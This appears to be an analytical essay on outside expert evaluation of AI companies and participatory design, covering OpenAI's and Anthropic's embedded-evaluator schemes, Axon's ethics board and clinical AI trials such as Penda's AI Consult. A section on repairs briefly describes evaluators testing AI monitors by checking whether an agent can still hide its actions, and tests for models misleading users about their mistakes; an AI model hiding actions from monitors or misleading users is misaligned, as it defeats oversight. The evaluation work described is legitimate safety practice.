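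Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI calls its own researchers the primary audience and expects them to use the findings to improve safety. One newsletter compares the arrangement to contract work. The arrangement is closer to joint design than to an audit, since OpenAI can use Goodfire's findings to change a model that is still in training. OpenAI gains expertise it may lack, but Goodfire's reports are not an independent judgement of the models it helps to improve.

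#### The two schemes compared

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR in the top tier; SecureBio in the lowest; Faculty at an early stage | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Staff and time | Six METR employees, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six Apollo employees for four months; six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices for METR; one chapter of a risk report for SecureBio | A separate, agreed question for each organisation |
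| Access | For METR, roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, records and staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal messaging; for Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; SecureBio needs approval | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
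| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

### Less than employee-like access

Critics found OpenAI's programme much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

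This restriction undermines one of the main reasons for working inside, which is that employees, as Von Arx said, "help you find your blind spots". Employees with something critical to say are the most likely to hold back. An engineer worried about a training run might mention it over lunch, but probably not if the evaluator first has to tell the company.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages either. These messages can show what people thought before they knew an evaluator would ask. An official record might show that a model passed a safety test, while the messages show that two engineers considered the test too easy.

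As thezvi points out, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, since Altman had already publicly promised the access.

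OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can get official statements about things they hear informally. Nobody has settled how such an evaluation should work, and a four-month trial is a reasonable way to find out. But Altman had already set a standard by promising employee-like access, and employees can normally write to their colleagues. Until OpenAI extends the access, the studies will be useful but narrow.

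The lack of standards also gives companies an advantage in negotiations. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood described something similar after investigating the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they knew that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting evaluators after the next serious incident, and this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

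### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research gives an early idea of what such access can produce. The work is separate from the embedded scheme and began well before it, but METR had unusually deep access from 12 August to 29 October. It could interview staff and see data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and Anthropic's estimates of its models' progress.

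METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this figure very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's estimate using Anthropic's own index of test results was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included new models that nobody outside the company could use.

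The conclusion depended on inside access even more than this small difference suggests. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The results from unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the inside evidence seems to have changed the team's mind.

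METR worked closely with Anthropic and still disagreed with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR was also sceptical of evidence from Anthropic's own staff. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered without much effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. This also suggests that critics shouldn't expect too much from access to messages, because evaluators would still have to decide which ones to believe.

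The public saw much less than METR did. METR reported that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR had seen no sign of a major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its understanding had changed several times and it wasn't confident. An outside economist who might have been able to test that reasoning could read only the conclusion.

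Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that an exact account of what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would also show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. He may be right, but Anthropic benefits commercially from the redactions, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed.

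METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. An evaluator who has read the full text can also judge the redactions, as METR did on four criteria when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March. This is better than a company's unsupported assurance, but people who distrust METR gain little from it, because they can't check its conclusions even if the contract protects its right to state them.

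### Evaluators who suggest repairs

Embedded evaluators find faults while the developer's staff can still repair them, and the staff will naturally ask the evaluators how to do it. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they found in the safeguards it was using, though neither had verified this. If METR goes ahead with the second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, it may have to judge repairs that followed from its own findings. If it also advised on those repairs, it would face a version of what accountants call a self-review threat.

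How serious this is depends on what METR has to judge. A repair to a monitor is fairly easy to test, regardless of who suggested it, by checking whether an agent can still hide its actions. METR could improve the test by having people who took no part in the first exercise try new attacks, since repeating the old ones would mainly show that OpenAI had fixed the problems in the report.

Transluce will have a harder time, because there is no simple way to check whether a set of tests covers everything important. Suppose it tells OpenAI this winter that OpenAI's tests neglect cases where models mislead users about their mistakes, and OpenAI adds tests for this. When Transluce returns in 2027, it may judge the coverage good because the new tests match its own idea of what matters. Someone from another organisation would be better placed to judge them.

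So the accountants' exception for advice that comes out of an audit may not be enough. Where checking a repair calls for judgement, someone other than the adviser should do it, which takes more people than the current schemes provide. METR has six employees at Anthropic, and can hardly keep some of them out of every discussion of repairs so that they can check the repairs later. Anthropic could ask another evaluator to check them, but would first have to give that evaluator similar access.

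## The case that taking part without power changes little

METR can publish a warning about one of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model. The most sceptical critics of joint design think who makes the decision matters more than how early the experts arrive or how much they see. They argue that if the developer sets the question, owns the result and may ignore the advice, the experts' participation leaves the decisions with the developer. It may even do harm, because the public may trust a product more than it should when the developer says it worked with experts.

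The argument is older than AI. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It also describes how British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs, which made it look as if local people had a part in colonial rule. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

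Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misuse of such projects "participation-washing" and give an economic reason to expect it. A company may find it worthwhile to pay for workshops before a launch, when it needs to learn what people want. Afterwards it makes money by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost. Advice from nurses in one hospital may not suit a clinic in another country, but new workshops there would reduce the profit. Sloane and colleagues therefore expect early consultation to lose value as a product spreads, unless someone has set aside money for more consultation.

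### What participants get to decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues checked how much power participants have in practice. They collected 80 research papers whose authors had used participatory methods to design an AI system, in fields such as healthcare, education and public services. They recorded what the participants could influence and how often they took part.

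| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |

In 74 of the projects, the project leaders also chose the participants. Most teams asked people for their preferences or values, and the researchers then decided what to do with the answers.

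The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about AI systems and would probably have missed a project whose participants talked the team out of using AI. If anything, the other figures may overstate participants' influence, since teams that publish papers about participation probably care about it more than most. However, many of the participants were users or members of affected communities, and a team might listen more carefully to a domain expert such as a surgeon.

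Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Many had wanted to give participants more say but lacked the time, the money or their managers' support. One, who worked in industry, admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Another doubted that companies would change their plans because of what participants wanted.

The paper came out less than a year after ChatGPT, so most of the projects probably had nothing to do with chatbots. The teaching chatbot only partly fits the pattern. An education scholar set its goals, which would have placed it among the eight most open projects in the table, but the paid experts only edited the developers' draft rubric. One university team is too little evidence to tell whether experts generally have more power over language models than they had over earlier systems.

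### Experts as sources of data

In a 2022 paper, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan made a related complaint about the "deskilling" of domain expertise in AI development. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning papers define and involve experts, uses "deskilling" for work that ignores or devalues the breadth and depth of what experts know, and cites cases ranging from farmers to doctors.

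Suppose a developer asks a radiologist to mark 2,000 chest scans as "normal" or "abnormal". The radiologist may notice that half of the abnormal scans come from one old machine, or that many of these patients needed a different test altogether. The labelling form has no space for either remark, so the developer receives the labels without learning about these problems with the data set.

Developers in this position want to copy experts' skill into a machine while treating the experts themselves as interchangeable. *What Makes An Expert?* finds a sign of this in papers that don't specify their experts' areas of expertise. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) recommends that developers document and justify the expertise they rely on, so that readers know whose knowledge a team used to validate a system. It also recommends that they draw on knowledge that data labelling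 can't conveniently capture.

Rubrics partly answer this complaint, because a physician who writes a criterion gives the developer a reason as well as a verdict, and can penalise a mistake the developer had never considered. But the physician still has no say in how the developer uses the score. Status also matters, as *What Makes An Expert?* acknowledges. A senior doctor can refuse a tedious or badly designed task more easily than someone who labels data for a living, and will probably be heard if she complains.

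Advisory councils are a good test of the wider argument because their members tend to be prominent people who meet the company's leaders in person. If a company overrules even them on an important question, experts who work through a labelling website can hardly expect to have more influence.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes the Taser stun gun and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board to advise it on AI products for policing. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's job was to guide the company and "not to formally approve particular products".

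In other respects the terms were fairly good. Axon promised to involve the board as early as possible in developing new products, and its engineers answered detailed questions. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Members could speak freely about a product once it was public, but had to keep what they knew confidential while it was in development or if Axon abandoned it.

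Axon chose the first members, with some advice from people it had already recruited. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined, some because of the confidentiality agreements. An open letter of April 2018, available from the digital rights organisation EFF (2018), warned that the process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. The board admitted that it was less diverse than it should be.

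#### Advice that Axon took

The board's early record counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. According to Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*, the company also accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, its first product that could read number plates. The members later credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

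On face recognition, at least, an advisory board helped keep a whole feature off the market, which went beyond advising on the wording of a button.

#### The drone

The members set out their side of the later dispute in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They had spent more than a year on Axon's idea for a Taser-equipped drone. They reviewed a proposal for a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. It knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also described the controls a responsible pilot would need.

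Then a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days later, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, together with live surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant surveillance. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board. Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only", but that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who later led the proposal for private audits of AI companies.

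Smith gave a different account in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022), an Associated Press report. He said he had published the idea partly out of anger that the police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and that he wanted to start a public conversation. He was now pausing the project to talk to more people, and he thought it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. In a statement printed by Police Magazine, he called the drone "an idea, not a product". Axon hadn't hidden the disagreement. Its announcement, which UAS Vision reprinted, mentioned that the board had voted on the police version.

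Both accounts give the same order of events, which supports the critics. An 8 to 4 vote didn't stop Axon from announcing a far more ambitious plan within weeks. Axon paused the plan only after most of the board publicly resigned, although Smith attributed the pause to the wider discussion. The members had some power, but it came from their reputations and their freedom to resign, so they could use it only once.

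#### After the resignations

In September 2022 Axon created a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, that it advised on "a limited number of products per year", and that its website had no public reports. The old board's reports had apparently disappeared from the site. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September, Axon had not sold any Taser drones, but a spokesperson said the company was still exploring them, mainly for police use.

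Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish the evaluations behind that claim. The provincial privacy regulator said it had not approved the trial, but the police said they only had to submit an assessment. By April 2026, the police had not yet reported the results, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

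Axon did not necessarily break its word. The board had objected to face recognition as it stood in 2019, and asked for much greater accuracy and equal performance across races before anyone reconsidered it. Axon may have met the accuracy condition, though it concedes that distance, lighting and angle can affect accuracy more for people with darker skin. But the board that set these conditions no longer existed to judge whether Axon had met them.

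### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its own council in October 2025 (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The members study subjects such as children's development, mental health and people's relationships with technology. Their role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. The council started with eight members (Gülen, *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*, 2025), and OpenAI's page later listed six.

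OpenAI had already consulted some of these experts informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. It says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) also credits the council with help on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. This kind of advice is useful, since a badly worded alert could make a worried parent angry, but it is about how to build features that OpenAI had good reasons to build anyway.

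At about the time OpenAI announced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would begin to allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he stood by the decision when people criticised it. The council had first met only the week before OpenAI announced it. Whatever individual members may have said in private, the council as a body had little chance to discuss whether OpenAI should allow erotica before Altman announced that it would.

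The account of the members' objections comes from the press, not from a signed letter like the one from Axon's board. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* describes a unanimous protest in January 2026, in which members warned of emotional dependence and suicide. Because this account is secondhand, the word "unanimous" deserves some caution. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which followed reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, states only that the council appeared to oppose the feature.

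According to Engadget, OpenAI said it wanted to "treat adult users like adults". It first planned to release the feature at the start of 2026. After the reports of the council's opposition, it still intended to go ahead, but with text only and no explicit images, audio or video. The limit might have been a concession to the council, but it might equally have come from worries about fake images of real people. It does little to address emotional dependence, which can develop through text alone.

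The critics would recognise this pattern from the projects Delgado and colleagues studied, where participants could often discuss how a team would use AI but not whether it should. But OpenAI, unlike Axon, never promised to consult its council before announcing a product. It wrote at the outset that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

### Ways to share power

Critics have proposed several remedies, which differ in how much control the developer gives up.

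Pay is the easiest concession to make. Sloane and colleagues want companies to treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and compensating those who agree. These terms are fair, but they don't give participants a say in decisions. Axon paid its AI ethics board properly but still overrode it. A large fee might also make members less willing to resign.

A duty to answer would require more of the developer. Axon's board asked the company in 2019 to respond publicly to its recommendations, and a contract could turn such a request into an obligation. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to write down why it thought adults could use an erotic chatbot without becoming dependent on it, or what it would do for those who did. The council could have checked the reasons, and so could everyone else if the answer was public. A company can always give a bland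 written answer, but a journalist or a court could still compare it with what happened later.

Contributors can also keep ownership of what they supply. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community refused to give the recordings to companies and set its own rules for their use. Māori people must carry out any project that uses the recordings, and the project must benefit them directly. A company that wants the data has to negotiate. By contrast, Masakhane, a network of more than 400 volunteers working on translation for African languages, lets participants veto or object to decisions within the project, but Birhane and colleagues fear that companies could still use its published data for their own profit.

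Ownership works well for recordings because a community can restrict access to them. It is harder to apply to a consultant's judgement, since a developer that has read a good criterion will still know it after access ends. The teaching chatbot's experts faced this problem once the team had generated synthetic dialogues from the experts' own. Contracts can limit reuse, but only if someone can detect a breach.

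The strongest remedy is a veto on defined matters. A council might have no say over prices or design, for example, but OpenAI would need its consent to launch a sexual or romantic feature. The repair workers' union in Örebro had something close to a veto when it demanded a halt to the railway's new system, because the railway needed the union's members every day. An advisory council has no such leverage unless the company grants it.

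### The trouble with a veto

People who hold a veto but don't answer for the product can misuse the veto too. If a council approves a feature that goes wrong, newspapers will name its members, but if it blocks a feature that would have helped people, those people will probably never find out. A cautious member therefore has good reason to say no. Professional interests may push the same way, for instance if lawyers could veto a chatbot that explains tenants' rights for free. Veto holders could also use their position to win concessions on unrelated matters.

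The Taser drone shows that this worry is plausible. Axon claimed that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed. It didn't share the analysis with The Markup, so the figure deserves little trust, but four of the board's twelve members voted for the pilot. With a veto, the other eight could have blocked a trial that might have shown whether the drone saved lives. They were mostly Americans, Axon had picked the board's first members, and the board never claimed to represent everyone with a stake in policing.

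Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should hand control to its participants. Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that participation run by a private company can't replace democratic decisions, especially on matters such as the state's use of force. This argument applies to a board's veto as much as to the company's discretion. On their view, neither Rick Smith nor eight of his advisers should decide whether schools have armed drones. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, similarly told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

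Legislators are slow, however, and may never address questions like erotica in a chatbot. A company could therefore give its council the right to delay a release. The council would have to state its objection in writing within a fixed time. Only the company's directors could overrule it, and they would have to give their reasons publicly, so the company could no longer quietly ignore its experts. The company would remain responsible for the product.

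## Does early expert involvement make systems safer?

The ideal experiment would have several teams build the same system, half with domain experts from the first week and half without. Researchers would then randomly assign the versions to clinics and count how many patients came to harm. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of an AI system. Medicine is the best place to look for evidence because researchers there routinely measure outcomes, but most medical trials compare a tool with no tool. They can show that a tool built with doctors is useful, but not whether it would have been less useful without the doctors' involvement.

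### Two alerts for the same patients

The closest trial tested alerts based on simple rules rather than AI. Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, randomly assigned 28 primary care clinics in Colorado to one of two pop-up alerts. Both reminded clinicians to consider a beta-blocker for patients with a certain kind of heart failure. One alert came from the vendor of the clinics' record system. The researchers designed the other with clinicians and patients, and tested it with clinicians before launch.

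Clinicians dismissed the jointly designed alert 38% of the time, compared with 71% for the vendor's. The jointly designed alert led to 15 prescriptions in 106 appearances, while the vendor's led to none in 59, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

Differences in the alerts' buttons may have caused part of this gap. The vendor's alert had a "dismiss" button, whereas the easiest way to close the other alert was to accept it, which prepared an order for the drug. Two clinicians accidentally ordered a beta-blocker through that alert. The pharmacy processed both orders, but neither patient collected the medicine. Trinkley and colleagues excluded both orders from their results.

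None of the 15 patients who were prescribed a beta-blocker had an adverse drug event, but that sample is far too small to show that the alert was safe. The trial also had 28 clinics but only one alert of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of designing with clinicians from the effect of the designers' skill.

### Chatbots designed with patients and staff

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in China of PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before a hospital appointment and writes a report for the specialist. Patients, nurses, doctors and administrators helped design it. In tests with simulated patients before the main trial, PreA did better than a version of the same model that had been further trained on local consultations. That version offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed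 to suggest a necessary test in 39%, according to a commentary by Basu (2026), *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*.

Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design is a better strategy than passively collecting local data. But if the two versions differed only in the extra training, as their description suggests, the simulation mainly shows that a chatbot gets worse when it copies hurried consultations, not how PreA would have performed without the co-design. Basu also sees the result only as a reason for further tests, because the patients were simulated.

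In the main trial, patients who used PreA on their own then spent 3.1 minutes with the specialist, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who used no chatbot. Shorter consultations aren't necessarily safer, and Basu points out that nobody checked the diagnoses against a reliable standard or counted adverse events.

The trial in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* has a similar problem. All 2,113 participants used a co-designed chatbot, and a randomly chosen group took online lessons first. That group scored higher on health awareness, which is evidence for the lessons, but the paper recommends co-design.

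Research on health programmes that don't use AI hasn't settled the question either. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement* reviews 38 digital programmes for parents of young children. Of the 24 that involved some co-design, 16 (67%) showed some evidence of working, as did 10 of the 14 (71%) that reported no co-design. The review counted anything from asking parents which platform they preferred to working with them on every part of the programme as co-design, so the comparison may hide a benefit from more thorough co-design. *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research*, a review of nutrition research, found no study that had tested the effect of participation itself, and called for trials that vary how much people take part.

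### Predicting sepsis

Without a direct test, supporters of joint design tend to rely on case studies. An early example involves Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, while the model was still in development, clinicians, administrators and data scientists planned how staff would respond to its predictions. Every hour, the model estimated a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours.

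Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, described how Duke brought Sepsis Watch into everyday use. The system had hardly any downtime during its six-month pilot, but it is less clear whether patients benefited. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the figures it gives, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, describe care before the launch. The review also mentions a later study that tested the model on 205,005 visits at another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but not whether the workflow Duke's staff designed would suit another hospital.

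People often contrast Sepsis Watch with the sepsis model from Epic, which sells record software to hospitals. Version 1 of Epic's model used the same fixed formula everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, independent researchers measured AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than guessing at the worst site.

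According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022 and has it learn from each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 in a test on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems, but also large differences between institutions and many false alarms.

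A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, because most patients never develop sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it. A model that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others will raise about 180 alerts, nearly four in five of them false. Nurses who get mostly false alerts all day may stop reading them.

Epic's history therefore gives only partial support for joint design. Training the model locally is the most obvious reason for the improvement, and a company can do that without consulting clinicians. But how many alerts staff can handle, and how they should respond to each, depends on how a ward works. The people who tested version 2 recommend that hospitals plan for false alarms and silence some alerts, and clinicians could help decide which ones.

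### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows that a developer can involve experts and still miss important problems. In an earlier accuracy test, an international panel of retina specialists decided the correct answer for each of 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* states that all of these photographs were "gradable". The test therefore excluded photographs too dark or blurred to judge, which a clinic could produce on any day.

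In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They reported that conditions there affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. The retina specialists could tell Google what a diseased eye looks like, but the nurses knew what happens when the photographs are taken, which no set of good photographs would have revealed.

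Researchers later tested the system inside the national programme, on patients whom clinics could photograph in at least one eye, and it did about as well as retina specialists (*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). The system could still work despite its early difficulties, but its laboratory accuracy was a poor guide to how it would fit into a clinic. Beede told NZ Optics, in *Adding a human perspective to AI*, that including different perspectives during design was "just one part" of the work, and that developers also need to study a system in real clinics before deploying it widely.

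### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most detailed recent case comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports how Penda and OpenAI tested it.

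#### How Penda changed the tool

In the version Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and gave 85 of the answers one of the top two marks on a five-point scale. None was harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. A green mark means the tool found no problems, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red warning pops up and stays until the clinician acknowledges it. At first, Penda planned for the tool to check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Tests showed this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to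 the next.

Penda kept the red warning for missing vital signs but relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history, which had set off too many alarms. Clinicians' comments helped stop the tool from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't do. After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that answers arrived too slowly, so engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

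#### Fewer errors

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics and covered almost 40,000 visits. (The paper gives the total as 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 didn't. A panel of 108 physicians selected by OpenAI looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

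In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found them in about 49% with it.

The physicians judged care from the notes alone, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. The physicians also often disagreed about what counted as an error, with a kappa of only about 0.2 to 0.3. When GPT-4.1, the model behind HealthBench's grader, judged the same kind of notes, it estimated a 22% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that this estimate may be too high because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy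 a language model.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the gap, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

Patients' own behaviour can also be misleading. Those who received unsuitable medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable medicine (12.3%). The first group may just have been pleased to get a prescription. A developer who judged the tool by how satisfied patients seemed could encourage the wrong treatment.

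### The trial that followed

A trial focused on patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as return visits for symptoms, unplanned hospital transfers or missed diagnoses.

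Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. But the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool prevented treatment failures. The tool did improve the quality of notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged by a panel of Kenyan family physicians.

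The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. A developer could improve the model's advice and still see little benefit if clinicians respond to it this way.

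The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths. An experiment comparing two versions of the same tool would probably need even more, since both versions might help.

A two-week follow-up may also miss some of the harm that a tool prevents. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the defect, and Njeri said she would otherwise have sent the child home. The defect might not have caused trouble until after the 14 days had passed.

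The second study was also more independent of OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the first study and took part in the analysis. It had no role in the second, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool. Two of Penda's researchers worked on both studies and hold stock options in the company. The second study's disappointing main result is somewhat more believable because neither company had much reason to want it.

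### What made the difference?

Even if AI Consult helps patients, the benefit could come from experts' input to the model, from how the tool fits into a visit, or from the support clinicians received when they started using it.

Expert input is the hardest of these to assess. Penda gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, summaries of clinical guidelines and examples of when to warn, but nobody compared the result with GPT-4o under generic instructions. The experts joined early in the tool's design but after GPT-4o had been trained, so Penda's experience can't show what would happen if doctors helped design a model before training.

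The evidence is better for fitting the tool into the visit. Penda's tool already gave good advice in 2024, but clinicians ignored much of it. The clinic also had a reason unrelated to medical knowledge to change the timing, thresholds and speed of the warnings. But Penda never compared errors between the 2024 and 2025 versions, so nobody knows how many mistakes the redesign prevented.

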